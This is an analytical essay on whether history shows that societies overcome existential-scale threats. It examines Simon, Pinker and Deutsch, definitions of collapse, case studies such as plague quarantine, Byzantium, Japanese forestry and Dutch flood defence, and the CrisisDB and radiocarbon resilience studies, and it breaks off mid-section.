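# Have societies overcome existential-scale threats before? Historical precedent, collapse studies and existential risk

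## What does the argument from history claim?

The argument from precedent is that societies have overcome severe threats before, so present societies will probably overcome theirs. People use it about climate change, nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and artificial intelligence, often in reply to someone who worries about existential risk. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, and existential risk is the chance of one. Much of the evidence for and against the argument comes from historians and archaeologists, who study how particular societies coped or collapsed, mostly without human extinction in mind.

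The belief behind the argument predates the current debate. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) observed that many people prefer to think modern civilisation, with its science, energy and knowledge of history, should survive crises that ancient societies could not. He asked how firm that belief was, and guessed that many who know some history privately doubt it.

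### The premises

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Past societies faced severe threats.
2. They overcame those threats by cumulative effort and institutional learning, meaning lasting changes in rules, organisations or records that made them better at handling a later threat.
3. Present technological threats resemble the past ones in the ways that matter.
4. So we should expect to overcome present technological threats.

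Nobody disputes premise 1. The premises can support the conclusion but don't prove it, and a sensible defender will not claim that they do. How strongly they support it depends on how often premise 2 held and how close the resemblance in premise 3 is.

The phrase "they overcame" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some societies overcame the threats they faced, that most did, or that humanity survived while particular societies perished. If nine societies in ten perished and the tenth passed on what it knew, humanity would have an excellent record even though most societies had failed. A defender of the argument therefore has to specify which of these records they are citing.

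### Simon, Pinker and Deutsch

The economist Julian Simon offered a detailed mechanism for premise 2. In the conclusion of *The Ultimate Resource*, he argues that more people and higher incomes raise the demand for a resource, which raises its price. Inventors and entrepreneurs respond by looking for new supplies and substitutes. Many of them fail, at their own cost, but in a free society some eventually succeed, and the price ends up lower than it was before the shortage. People are then better off than if the problem had never come up. One of his examples is the shift in energy from wood to coal to oil to nuclear power. In *Resources and Population*, a 1996 article for physicists, Simon offered to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material human welfare would improve, and let his opponent pick the trend, the country and the year.

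This explains copper well, but it works only if prices rise early enough to warn people, there is time to search for a solution, and most of the searchers can fail without disaster. It is much less clear that any of these conditions would hold in a nuclear war or after a pathogen escaped. The bet has a similar limit, because it can be settled only if both parties survive.

Simon also defended premise 3, writing that people err in thinking their own age different from all earlier ones, especially in its dangers. He granted one large exception, which is that life expectancy at birth can rise from 25 years to 75 only once. But if an age can differ that much from all earlier ones in its benefits, we need a separate reason to think it doesn't differ in its dangers. The political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon makes the point more cautiously in *Ingenuity Theory*. He writes that every generation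 feels it lives on the edge of chaos, and that in the end people often manage well, but he also asks whether something about the world has now changed.

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker wants us to treat genuine threats as "problems to be solved". His main contribution to the argument is a list of precedents for premise 2. The world dealt with atmospheric nuclear testing and the ozone hole, and it survived Stalin and Mao, who both had nuclear weapons, and the brinkmanship of the Cold War. It also cut nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent and the carbon dioxide emitted per dollar of GDP by 44 per cent. The institutional half of the premise appears in *The Enlightenment Is Working* (Pinker 2018) as the Enlightenment ideal that institutions can channel human ingenuity and benevolence into progress.

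The list mixes different kinds of cases. Governments acted to stop atmospheric nuclear testing, but people outlived Stalin without obviously having solved anything. Emissions per dollar can also fall while total emissions rise.

On premise 3, Pinker rejects the claim that ours is the first civilisation able to destroy itself, and points out that most past civilisations have been destroyed. This doesn't quite answer the claim, because a civilisation that falls to plague or conquest has not destroyed itself, and its fall leaves others standing. His argument is stronger when he says that technology gives us defences our ancestors lacked, such as the means to track an asteroid and nudge it off course. He likens the threat of annihilation by artificial intelligence to the Y2K bug, the date error that people feared would crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000. One version of the fear, he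 argues, assumes that designers would be brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. *Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people could create a dangerous system inadvertently. It also accuses Pinker of normalcy bias, the habit of expecting things to go on as they have, because he takes comfort from how small a part biological weapons have played in modern warfare.

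The most ambitious support for premise 3 comes from the physicist David Deutsch (2005), in *Slightly expanded version of the talk I gave at the TEDGlobal Conference*. He argues that if the laws of physics do not forbid something, only a lack of knowledge can stop us from doing it. Problems are therefore inevitable but soluble. Pinker quotes his example of our ancestors before they learned to make fire, when people must have died of cold on top of the materials that would have saved them. In one sense the weather killed them, but the deeper explanation is that they did not know how to make a fire. On this view old and new threats are very similar, because each is fundamentally a gap in knowledge.

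If a problem is soluble, a solution is possible, but the argument from precedent draws a stronger conclusion about what to expect. Deutsch acknowledges that we can survive or fail to survive, depending on whether we create the relevant knowledge in time. The laws of physics don't guarantee that we will create it in time.

Deutsch went further in a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation. He said an asteroid ten kilometres across would once have wiped out the genus *Homo*, but today would only mean higher taxes. That is optimistic, since nobody has yet deflected anything near that size. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a jar that may hold a black one, which is fatal to whoever draws it. Deutsch answered that every white ball we draw reduces the number of black balls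 left, though he added that this is not a law of nature and the next ball could be black.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

Pinker and Deutsch both say that many societies collapsed, and if they are right, premise 2 cannot be true of all societies. Roman (2023), in *Theories and Models*, adds that societies had typically survived the same kind of shock before the one that people blame for their end. The Minoans on Crete had known earthquakes, and Rome had known barbarian attacks on its frontier. Roman makes this point against the theory that a single shock explains a collapse, which Tainter instead explains by the smaller return from each added layer of organisation. But the point also weakens the argument from precedent, because a citizen of Rome could have cited centuries of repelled invasions as evidence that Rome would survive the next one, and he would eventually have been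 wrong.

A different difficulty for Premise 3 is that no threat in recorded history was existential for the whole species. When a society failed, other people survived to take over its land or copy its useful inventions. The closest case Deutsch offers is a bottleneck in the human population some 70,000 years ago. Even for ordinary collapse, Steel, Phillips and colleagues (2024) warn in *A forward-looking approach to climate change and the risk of societal collapse* that generalising from past cases is very uncertain, because contemporary societies are so much larger, richer and more technologically complex.

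The cases we hear about may also be a biased sample. Simon argued that humans must tend to create more than they use up, since otherwise the species would have died out long ago. But any species able to make that argument has survived so far, whether through a reliable tendency or through luck. Inferring the tendency from our survival is a form of survivorship bias, the error of judging from survivors because the failures are missing from the sample.

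### A ladder of severity

The word "disaster" covers events of very different sizes, which makes it easy to infer from "societies have survived disasters" that "humanity will survive this one." Five levels of size are enough to distinguish these events.

| Rung | What people lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Local disaster | A town or district, while the wider society carries on | Pompeii |
| State termination | A ruling body, through collapse, conquest, coup or a change of dynasty | The end of the Carolingian Empire |
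| Societal collapse | Much of a society's political and economic organisation, within a short time | Mycenaean Greece |
| Global catastrophe | Lives and wealth worldwide, with recovery still possible | A nuclear war whose survivors rebuild |
| Existential catastrophe | Humanity itself, or most of its future potential for good | A ten-kilometre asteroid striking the Earth in the time of early humans |

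Roman cites Pompeii as a catastrophe that wiped out a whole social system but was too local to bring down the society around it. The Carolingian Empire ended as a state, but Tainter does not consider this a collapse. He sees it as an unsuccessful attempt at empire building that never established the level of complexity whose loss would count as one. The examples on the top two rungs are hypothetical.

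Those two rungs differ in whether humanity can recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) compares two catastrophes that do similar damage. One leaves the survivors with knowledge, coordination and the capacity to rebuild, while the other permanently removes these, so the futures after them could be very different. A collapse can last a very long time and still be recoverable, and it can be existential even if some people survive. Deutsch told Patel that even a deliberate attempt to unleash hell all over the world would leave survivors, who would resolve never to do it again. If they could never rebuild, the same war would belong one rung higher. But anyone who says that a collapse would be existential has to explain why the survivors would permanently lose the ability to reorganise.

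### What counts as a collapse?

Scholars define "collapse" differently, and defenders and critics of the argument will count different numbers of failures if they use different definitions. Tainter says that a society has collapsed when it shows "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". He considers a level established if the society has been at it, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations. A loss is rapid if it takes no more than a few decades, and he calls anything slower weakness or decline. The signs include less division into ranks and occupations, less central control, fewer monuments, less trade, and a smaller territory under a single political unit. Jared Diamond's definition, which *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) quotes, also includes population loss. He defines collapse as a drastic fall in population,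 complexity or both, over a considerable area and for an extended time.

A simpler approach is to count the ends of states. Its great advantage is that historians can often date them, but a palace coup and the ruin of a whole region each count as one.

The newest proposed definition, from Steel, Phillips and colleagues, is based on human needs. It defines collapse as a reduction in collective capacity that leads to a loss of basic functioning which is difficult to reverse. Collective capacity is the material and organisational means by which people create mutual benefits. For a society, losing basic functioning means a widespread inability to meet essential needs such as physical security, housing and food. A companion paper by Steel, Belotti and colleagues (2024), *A dynamic collapse concept for climate change*, adds that the loss must be pervasive. The definition does not require collapse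 to be fast, and the same research group expects that a collapse from climate change would take a long time.

The end of the European colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century shows how much these definitions differ. The empires had lasted for generations, so they had an established level of complexity, and they broke up within a few decades. Each then governed a much smaller territory, and elites in the imperial capitals no longer controlled the rest. Both changes are on Tainter's list of signs. Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter*, conclude that if collapse means simplification, this was a collapse, although most people would celebrate it. A defender of Tainter could reply that the new states were themselves complex societies, so the loss was less substantial than a map suggests. But the territory did break up, and Tainter makes no exception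 for welcome cases.

Under the needs-based definition, the end of the colonial empires was not necessarily a collapse. An empire that splits into functioning independent states loses complexity but keeps its capacity to feed, house and protect people. Whether each new state functioned has to be judged country by country. Counting states gives a different result again, because the colonial governments ended while the British and French states continued.

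A critic of the argument from history can therefore lengthen the list of failures by defining collapse as a loss of complexity or the end of a state, while a defender can shorten it by defining collapse as a failure to meet people's needs. The definition also affects which evidence matters. Scholars disagree about whether the Classic Maya collapsed, but they agree that a class of divine kings largely disappeared. Under the needs-based definition, they should ask whether the population fell through starvation, disease and war or because people moved away in search of something better, which is often hard to find out for ancient societies. It therefore makes sense to define "societal collapse" much as Tainter does, as a rapid and large loss of a society's political and economic organisation, and to ask separately how badly people fared.

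### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

How badly people fare in a disaster depends on more than the size of the event. Disaster researchers distinguish the hazard (the dangerous event itself) from exposure (how much of a society it reaches) and vulnerability (how badly it hurts the society when it does).

For Tuvalu, a small island state in the Pacific, the hazard is flooding by the sea, which can contaminate fresh water and in time break up an island. Exposure is high because the flooding could make the country's entire territory uninhabitable. Its vulnerability is not yet fully determined. If the government dissolved and the people became stateless refugees, their needs for shelter, food and health care might go unmet, and Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo would call that a collapse. They would not call the loss of the islands a collapse if other countries admitted the people as residents and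 went on recognising Tuvalu as a state. In September 2023 Tuvalu amended its constitution to declare that it would continue to exist even without its territory. The amendment does not reduce the flooding, but it is an attempt to make the loss of the islands less damaging to the people who live on them.

The plan depends on host countries that the flood has not ruined. Most societies that survived a disaster could also hope for help from outside the affected area, or at least a place to flee to. When a hazard reaches the whole species, there is no such place, and people have to prevent it, limit its reach or withstand it with what they already have.

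## Which societies overcame severe threats, and how?

The argument from precedent depends on cases in which people's actions got their society through a severe threat. Four especially well-documented cases are plague control in Europe, the survival of the Byzantine Empire, forest regulation in Japan and flood defence in the Netherlands. In each case, governments or local boards changed their rules and kept records over generations, so institutional learning is at least a plausible explanation for the outcome.

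### Plague control in Europe

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347 and killed at least a third of the population. Further outbreaks followed for more than three centuries. Nobody knew that a bacterium caused the disease or that fleas carried it, but officials could see that it arrived with travellers and goods, and they based their defences on that observation.

The earliest known quarantine law comes from Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, a trading city on the Adriatic. In 1377 its council ruled that anyone coming from a plague area had to spend a month on a nearby islet or in the town of Cavtat before entering the city. Other ports later lengthened the wait to forty days, which gave quarantine its name. Venice opened a permanent plague hospital on an island in 1423 and made its health board permanent in 1486. By the mid-sixteenth century the other large cities of northern Italy had permanent boards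 too. These boards could close roads, burn bedding, shut families inside their houses and demand health passes from travellers. Milan's officials registered deaths with their causes from 1452, which helped them notice outbreaks early. Boards in different cities also sent one another news of infection.

This is one of the clearest examples of institutional learning, but the results came slowly. Around 1630, some 250 years after Ragusa's law, plague killed about a third of northern Italy's people, even though the region had the best health boards in Europe. In 1656 it killed perhaps half the population of Naples.

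Larger states eventually did better. The Habsburg rulers set up a sanitary cordon along their border with the Ottoman Empire in 1710 and made it permanent in 1728. Peasant soldiers manned watch posts along well over a thousand kilometres of frontier. Travellers from the Ottoman side waited at a quarantine station for 21 days when no plague was near and up to 84 days when it was, and guards could shoot anyone who tried to sneak across. The cordon lasted until 1871.

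In May 1720 the *Grand-Saint-Antoine* sailed into Marseille from the Levant after several people had died on board. The city's health board had strict rules, but it broke them because following them would have been expensive. The ship carried valuable cloth, some of it belonging to a city magistrate, and the board let the goods ashore to the ordinary quarantine station instead of keeping them on a remote island. Plague then killed nearly half of the city's roughly 90,000 people. The French government used troops to seal off the region, and the epidemic stayed in the south.

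The poor suffered most from these measures. Officials shut healthy people in with sick relatives, burned their belongings and stopped the trade that wage earners depended on. Richer families could leave before the gates closed. Peasants on the Habsburg frontier stood guard in return for their land.

Historians disagree about whether quarantine ended plague in Europe. Andrew Appleby suggested in 1980 that rats had become resistant to the disease. Paul Slack replied a year later that such resistance would not have lasted, and gave more credit to controls at ports and borders. Others point to changes in trade routes, or to the brown rat, which lives less closely with people than the black rat and largely replaced it. The timing counts against the brown rat explanation, because the species spread through much of Europe only in the eighteenth century, after plague had left England.

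If ships and caravans kept bringing plague in from Asia, border controls could have ended it in Europe, but if it survived in European rodents between outbreaks, something else must also have changed. In 2016 Kirsten Bos and colleagues recovered plague DNA from victims of the Marseille epidemic and found that it descended from the Black Death strain. Plague had therefore persisted somewhere for more than three centuries, but the DNA does not show where. The best evidence for quarantine is probably the Habsburg frontier, because plague remained common on the Ottoman side into the nineteenth century and became rare on the Habsburg side. But the two sides also differed in trade and climate, and plague sometimes crossed the frontier. It seems reasonable to give quarantine some of the credit, but how much is uncertain.

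Even on the most generous reading, Europeans took about 350 years to succeed. They had that long because even the worst epidemics left enough people to try again.

### The Byzantine Empire in the seventh century

In the 630s and 640s, Arab armies took Syria, Palestine and Egypt from the eastern Roman Empire, which historians usually call Byzantine from about this time. John Haldon's *The Empire That Would Not Die* (2016) describes a state that had lost more than half of its territory and perhaps three-quarters of its revenue. Egypt had supplied much of the grain for Constantinople, the capital. Arab forces then raided Anatolia (most of modern Turkey) for generations and besieged Constantinople in 717 and 718.

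The Byzantine government first pulled its surviving field armies back into Anatolia. It could no longer pay them fully in coin, so it spread them over districts that could feed them, and officials collected grain and equipment directly. Over several generations these districts became military provinces, called themes, whose generals eventually ran civil affairs as well. The emperors also broke up the old regional finance ministries and put smaller departments directly under the court. Many towns shrank to fortified hilltops.

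Resilience's *Inspirational Collapses?* (2026) says the empire appears to have willingly embraced localisation, giving soldiers land and leaving them to defend it. But the essay was not written by historians, as it acknowledges, and it questions how intentional the change was. In Haldon's account, the change was much more improvised. The armies settled where they could find food, and soldiers gradually came to live off land, without a single founding decree.

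The land tax, the officials who knew how to collect it, and Roman law all survived the contraction. Around 741 the emperor Leo III issued the *Ecloga*, a short handbook in Greek that adapted the much longer Latin collection of his predecessor Justinian. This was a conservative kind of institutional learning, in which the Byzantines kept most of what they already knew in a form that a poorer state could use.

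The danger took about a century to pass. Rebels overthrew the emperor seven times between 695 and 717. Peasants in the raided borderlands lost their harvests, and often their freedom, while those farther from the border fed the army. The government also moved whole populations to places where it needed farmers or soldiers.

Haldon attributes Byzantium's survival to several factors besides reorganisation. The Taurus mountains made Anatolia hard to hold from the south. Provincial elites depended on the court for their rank and income, so few had much to gain from changing sides, and a shared religion gave people a reason to hold out. Farmers in parts of Anatolia shifted towards cereals and livestock, which suited both the climate and the army's need for food. The Arabs also fought two long civil wars in the second half of the century, which repeatedly eased the pressure on Byzantium. Unlike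 the creation of new army districts, these wars were largely outside Byzantine control.

It is also debatable how much the empire overcame. The state avoided termination, the second rung on the ladder of severity, by becoming much smaller, and its rule over the people of Egypt and Syria ended in the 640s.

### Forests in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns brought peace to Japan after 1600, and a building boom followed. Lords built castles and towns, and Edo, now Tokyo, grew towards a million people. A fire in 1657 destroyed most of the city, which had to be rebuilt with new timber. In *The Green Archipelago* (1989), the historian Conrad Totman describes how loggers stripped most of the accessible old forest on the main islands within about a century. Soil and floodwater then ran off the bare slopes onto the rice fields.

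Totman divides the response into two stages. In the first, rulers restricted cutting. In a 1666 edict, the shogunate warned of erosion and silted rivers and told people to plant seedlings on bare hillsides. Lords closed forests, reserved valuable trees such as cypress for themselves, posted guards on roads and rivers, and limited the timber that people of each rank could use in a house. These rules slowed the damage but didn't produce much new wood.

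Large-scale planting came later, mostly from the second half of the eighteenth century. Villagers and foresters learned to raise cedar and cypress as a crop, and writers of farming manuals spread the methods. Because the trees take decades to mature, nobody would plant them without some assurance of owning part of the timber. Lords therefore offered villages a share under contracts that had to hold for a generation or more. Planting became widespread well over a hundred years after the first edict.

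The closures hurt villagers, who had relied on the woods for fuel, fodder and leaves to fertilise their fields. They now faced severe punishment for taking a reserved tree.

Several other things helped Japan's forests recover. The population stopped growing in the early eighteenth century, partly because of famine and partly because families limited their size, in some regions by infanticide. Rain and young volcanic soils help the forests regrow quickly, and farmers kept few sheep or goats to eat the seedlings. Fertiliser made from fish somewhat reduced demand on the woods. Much of it came from Hokkaido, where Japanese merchants put the indigenous Ainu to work in the fisheries. The recovery therefore looks less like a problem solved within Japan, since some of the harm fell on people beyond its borders.

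Rulers facing deforestation also had time to notice the problem and room to make mistakes. They could see bare hillsides and silted rivers years before the timber ran out, and if a policy failed in one valley, they could still try a better one in the next.

### Dutch flood defence

Much of the Netherlands lies below sea level, partly because people succeeded in draining it. From about the eleventh century, settlers drained peat bogs to farm them. Peat sinks as it dries, so fields that were once above the water sank below it, and the farmers needed more drainage and higher dykes. In 1421 a storm flooded most of the Grote Waard, a large farming district near Dordrecht, and part of it is still wetland.

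At first, villages looked after their own dykes. In the thirteenth century they began to join together in regional water boards, and the board for Rijnland, around Leiden, dates to at least 1255. Each landholder typically had to maintain a stretch of dyke in proportion to his land. An official called the dyke reeve inspected the dykes regularly and fined anyone whose section was weak. If the owner still did nothing, the board repaired the section and charged him a multiple of the cost. In some districts, an owner who could not maintain his section had to plant a spade in the dyke and surrender his land to whoever pulled it out and took over the duty.

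From the fifteenth century, the Dutch water boards added windmills to pump water, and many later replaced labour duties with taxes and hired contractors. They kept registers of who owed what. In 1684 Amsterdam fixed a standard water level, which became the basis for the Dutch system of measuring heights.

It is difficult to say when Dutch flood control succeeded. The water boards had seven centuries of experience when the North Sea broke through in 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. The government responded with the Delta Works, a system of dams and barriers that took over forty years to complete. Wealth greatly increased what the country could build, and it came from trade as much as from good dyke management. Each flood also left most of the country dry and able to help the flooded areas.

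Under the spade rule, small owners who could not pay carried the risk. *Economic inequality and institutional adaptation in response to flood hazards* (2018), by the historians Bas van Bavel, Daniel Curtis and Tim Soens, compares districts in the Low Countries and argues that unequal landholding weakened flood defence. Where many middling farmers owned the land, those who voted on dyke spending also lived behind the dyke. Large or absentee owners who held most of a district's land could treat a dyke as one investment among others, because they might lose some rent in a flood while their tenants could lose everything. In parts of coastal Flanders, large owners bought out the peasants in the later Middle Ages while spending on defences lagged, although the water boards still existed.

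This finding matters for the argument from precedent because institutional learning can decay even when the knowledge survives. The Flemish boards still knew how to build dykes, but the people who controlled the money had less reason to build them well.

### How common was success?

To estimate how often societies overcome severe threats, we need a list of threats compiled without regard to how they ended, not just four successes. The closest we have is CrisisDB, which the computational historian Daniel Hoyer, the complexity scientist Peter Turchin and their colleagues built on Seshat, a databank of past societies. CrisisDB covers 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2025) say in *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* that they wanted to avoid generalising from a few famous cases such as the fall of Rome.

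Drawing on an earlier version of the paper, FJehn (2024) explains in *What factors allow societies to survive a crisis?* how the team chose the crises. They consulted historians and searched the literature for periods of high stress, when unrest, institutional failure or instability seemed to be rising compared with the previous fifty years or so. They found 250 cases, of which 168 had enough evidence to analyse. This definition is useful here because a crisis does not have to end badly to count. The database includes both the French Revolution and the Meiji Restoration in Japan.

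For each crisis, the team coded fifteen possible consequences, such as population decline, civil war, conquest and the assassination of a ruler, and added them up to score its severity. Seshat's online *Crisis Consequences* records also have six entries for reform, covering the constitution, labour, unfree labour, voting rights, public goods and religion. Coders can mark each item present, absent or unknown, or record an inference.

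Unknown entries are a serious problem in the records of some early societies. Eleven of the fifteen consequences are unknown for the end of the Hohokam culture, in what is now Arizona, and all six kinds of reform are unknown for the Classic Maya. Counting only the known consequences will make a disaster look mild if nobody left a description of it.

Hoyer and colleagues found that the crises had no typical outcome and that their consequences did not correlate with one another. About half of the crises involved civil war, according to FJehn, and only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse. Most crises brought no reform of the kind Hoyer's team coded. Reform followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution and 23 per cent of those that did not, and more severe crises did not lead to more reform.

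These figures don't directly give the share of crises that ended in reform without mass violence, the outcome most relevant to the argument from precedent. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) calls mild outcomes rare but gives no percentage. We can still work out a rough upper limit. CrisisDB defines a revolution as an attempt to overthrow a government by force through mass mobilisation. If we treat every revolution as violent, peaceful reform can have occurred only in crises without one, and reform of any kind followed just 23 per cent of those. The share for all crises must therefore be below 23 per cent. If civil war was as common in these reform cases as in the whole sample, the limit halves to roughly one crisis in nine. That halving is only a guess, because reform and civil war may be related, and the remaining cases could still include massacres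 or epidemics.

An earlier set of figures is different. Dissident Voice's *Ages in Turmoil* (2025), apparently drawing on Turchin's book *End Times*, reports that 75 per cent of crises led to revolution or civil war and that 60 per cent ended the state through conquest or fragmentation. According to The Human Journey, Turchin's book is based on roughly 100 cases. The smaller sample may explain part of the difference, and I would not rely on figures reported second-hand in a magazine.

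The 60 per cent figure also includes states that ended, while FJehn's 5 per cent includes only collapses. The lower figure depends on strict coding, though. Seshat marks collapse as absent for the sixth-century crisis at Teotihuacan in Mexico, although the same record describes the city's eventual collapse.

CrisisDB probably misses some successes too. FJehn points out that very minor crises may be missing because nobody wrote them down. In the eighth century, ruling families of different religions in Indonesia's Medang kingdom had a rivalry that was recorded, but it stayed so peaceful that many historians don't regard it as a crisis. If chroniclers left out many similar rivalries, peaceful outcomes were more common than they are in the database.

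### British reform in the 1830s

*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) examines four of the milder cases closely: early republican Rome, nineteenth-century England, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the early twentieth century. Four divided by 168 is not a success rate, because the team chose these cases for study and says there were others.

Hoyer and colleagues date the English crisis from the Peterloo Massacre of 1819, when cavalry charged a crowd in Manchester that was demanding the vote. Wages had been under pressure since the middle of the eighteenth century, and workers were crowding into unhealthy industrial towns. University enrolments were also rising, which Hoyer and colleagues take as a sign that more ambitious people were competing for a limited number of good positions. Historians of the period tend to agree that England came closer to revolution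 than at any time since the seventeenth century.

Parliament responded in steps. In 1832 it gave the vote to smaller landholders and some townspeople, and in 1833 it abolished slavery in most of the empire. It changed the Poor Law in 1834. Protesters answered with the People's Charter of 1838, which demanded votes for all men, and Parliament rejected the Chartists' petitions. Strikes spread across the country in 1842. Parliament extended the vote further in 1867 and later, but women gained it on equal terms with men only in 1928. If success means that the reformers got what they asked for, it took most of a century.

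Hoyer and colleagues give much of the credit to a large group within the elite that was willing to make concessions, and to a state with enough money to carry out reforms. They add that the concessions came only after sustained protest. In places, their account makes the reforms sound more generous than they were. The new Poor Law was meant to cut spending on relief by making the able-bodied poor enter a workhouse, but they describe it as an attempt to increase support for people out of work. They also say that the 1867 reform gave the vote to all male citizens, when many men had to wait until 1918.

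The empire may also help explain why England avoided revolution. Millions of people emigrated, and the government paid some of their fares to Australia and New Zealand, with catastrophic results for the people already living there. Emigration eased the pressure at home and gave frustrated members of the elite somewhere to go. Hoyer and colleagues reply that France and Spain had colonies and still had revolutions, and that Ireland had higher emigration than England and more unrest. These are fair objections, but the case study leaves out Ireland, which belonged to the same state and where about a million people died in the famine that began in 1845. England's crisis looks mild partly because of this omission.

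The other three cases have their own difficulties. The Roman reforms held for about 150 years, but then the same disputes over land and debt helped start a century of civil violence. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs but made them pay for their land, and the dynasty fell in 1917. Hoyer and colleagues concede that Russia may have delayed its crisis more than averted it. They judge success over one or two generations, and fewer cases would count as successes over a longer period.

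### Who carried the burden?

In all these cases, the burden of keeping the state alive rarely fell on the people who made the decisions. Byzantine peasants fed the army, for instance, and Japanese villagers lost their woods. Adam Izdebski, Lee Mordechai and Sam White argued more generally in their 2018 article *The Social Burden of Resilience* that historians who call a past state resilient often overlook how it survived, which was frequently by shifting the burden onto poorer and weaker groups.

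When we say that a society overcame a threat, we are usually describing the state or the group that left the records. The same outcome could look like failure to the people who absorbed the loss, even if the alternative was worse. A defender of the argument from precedent could reply that it often was, since a peasant who paid heavy taxes in kind may still have been better off than one whose village had no army to defend it.

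A state can shift a burden only if there is another group that can bear it without revolting or dying. Hoyer and colleagues found that all four states they studied had expanded by conquest in the decades before their crises, which gave them extra land or revenue.

### What the successes have in common

The threats in the four long cases either recurred or developed slowly, so people could see the damage, try a response, and see whether it helped. They also had an authority that could usually enforce a rule against people who would profit from breaking it. Marseille in 1720 and coastal Flanders show what happened when authorities couldn't or didn't want to enforce such rules.

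Elite cooperation also seems to matter. In Hoyer and colleagues' contrasting example, the Mamluk rulers of fourteenth-century Egypt responded to plague and floods by spending heavily on monuments instead of relief, and civil war followed. They say the empire collapsed not long afterwards, but the Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. The comparison does at least include a society that did badly, unlike the list of successes.

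We chose plague control, Byzantium, Japan's forests and the Dutch dykes because they succeeded, so the features they share, such as good records and capable officials, may not explain their success. Northern Italy had both in 1630 and still suffered a devastating plague. The Sasanian Empire of Persia had a long-established administration and faced the same Arab armies as Byzantium, but it had fallen by 651. Byzantium may have survived because it had better institutions, or because it had the Taurus mountains and a capital that was very hard to take.

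To separate these explanations, we would need to compare societies that faced similar pressure but responded differently, including the ones that failed. Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that their four cases may have faced less pressure than the societies that broke down. They have not yet measured that pressure consistently across a large sample, and they say they need a broader, systematic set of cases before drawing general conclusions.

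## Do societies learn from disasters, and how long does the learning last?

If societies learn from disasters, a later disaster of the same size should hurt them less. Some researchers have tested this across many cases by tracking populations through repeated downturns. Others have studied what people did differently after a disaster and when they stopped doing it.

### Thirty thousand years of downturns

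The longest record comes from archaeology. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) compared 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, over 30,000 years. Nobody counted people for most of that time, so the study used radiocarbon dates as an index of population. More people burn more wood and leave more bones and seeds, so archaeologists tend to find more datable remains from the centuries when a region had more people. Adding up the dates, with the uncertainty of each, gives a curve that roughly tracks population.

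For each region, Riris and colleagues fitted a model of steady exponential growth and looked for periods when the curve fell clearly below it. They analysed 154 of these downturns and gave each one two scores. Resistance measures how little the population fell. Resilience measures how fully it had recovered by the end of the downturn. If *b* is the value of the curve at the start, *x* its lowest point and *e* its value at the end, the formulas are:

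Resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (|b| + |b − x|)

Resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1

Suppose the index starts at 100, drops to 60 and is back up to 90 when the downturn ends. The drop is 40, so resistance is 1 − 80/140, or 0.43. The remaining gap is 10, so resilience is 80/50 − 1, or 0.60. Resistance would be 1 for a population that never fell and 0 for one that died out.

Only about a third of the downturns cut the index by more than half. The median resilience was 0.64, equivalent to regaining about 78 per cent of the loss.

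Riris and colleagues tested several explanations for the differences between downturns and kept only one, the frequency of downturns, in their final models. Where downturns were more frequent, populations fell less (resistance) and recovered more fully (resilience). Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent in resilience, measured by eta-squared. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than people who lived by fishing or small-scale cultivation. Riris and colleagues think that food production made populations more vulnerable at first, but repeated exposure then made them better at coping.

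This seems to support the argument from precedent, but the study has limits. It left out regions where earlier research had found no significant downturn. People there may have had the fewest downturns and still resisted shocks best, so they are the cases most likely to weaken the link. Also, 65 of the 154 downturns have no clear cause, so we often can't tell whether a population faced the same hazard twice. Finally, the median downturn lasted 98 years, or about four generations, so hardly anyone who saw a typical downturn begin could have lived to see it end.

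The way the study measures frequency is a bigger problem. Riris and colleagues divide a downturn's place in the regional sequence by that downturn's own duration, then convert the result to a logarithm of events per thousand years. We might instead expect them to divide the number of downturns in a region by the length of the region's record. Under their formula, before the logarithm, a region's third downturn scores 60 if it lasted 50 years and 6 if it lasted 500, even if everything before it was identical. Shorter downturns therefore get higher frequency scores. They may also be shallower, because the population has less time to fall, so the formula could produce part of the link between frequency and resistance.

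A smaller flaw in the resilience score is that it uses the absolute size of the gap between a population's starting and final levels. A population that ends at 110 therefore gets the same 0.60 as one that ends at 90, and one that ends far above its starting level gets a negative score. Riris and colleagues noticed this in the Caribbean, Korea and the Central Plains of China, where some populations scored badly because they had grown past their old level.

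Archaeologists have also criticised the kind of curve that the study relies on. In 2021, W. Christopher Carleton and Huw Groucutt argued that summed radiocarbon dates mix real changes in human activity with uncertainty about the age of each item, so single points on the curve can mislead. The study's measures of resistance and resilience both depend on single points. Riris and colleagues used a statistical method that allows for dating errors when it identifies downturns, and they argue that any remaining distortion is unlikely to be systematic. In Live Science's *30,000 years of history reveals that hard times boost human societies' resilience*, the historian Dagomar Degroot, who was not involved in the study, called it important because influential work on climate and society has focused much more on collapse than on resilience.

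### Learning, selection and smaller shocks

Even if frequent downturns are associated with greater resilience, people may not have learned anything from them. At least three processes could produce the same pattern.

One kind of learning is deliberate, when people notice what failed, change it and teach the change to their children. Riris and colleagues suggest something similar, speculating that downturns give people a chance to learn about their landscape and strengthen the networks through which knowledge spreads. But they say these causal links still need rigorous testing.

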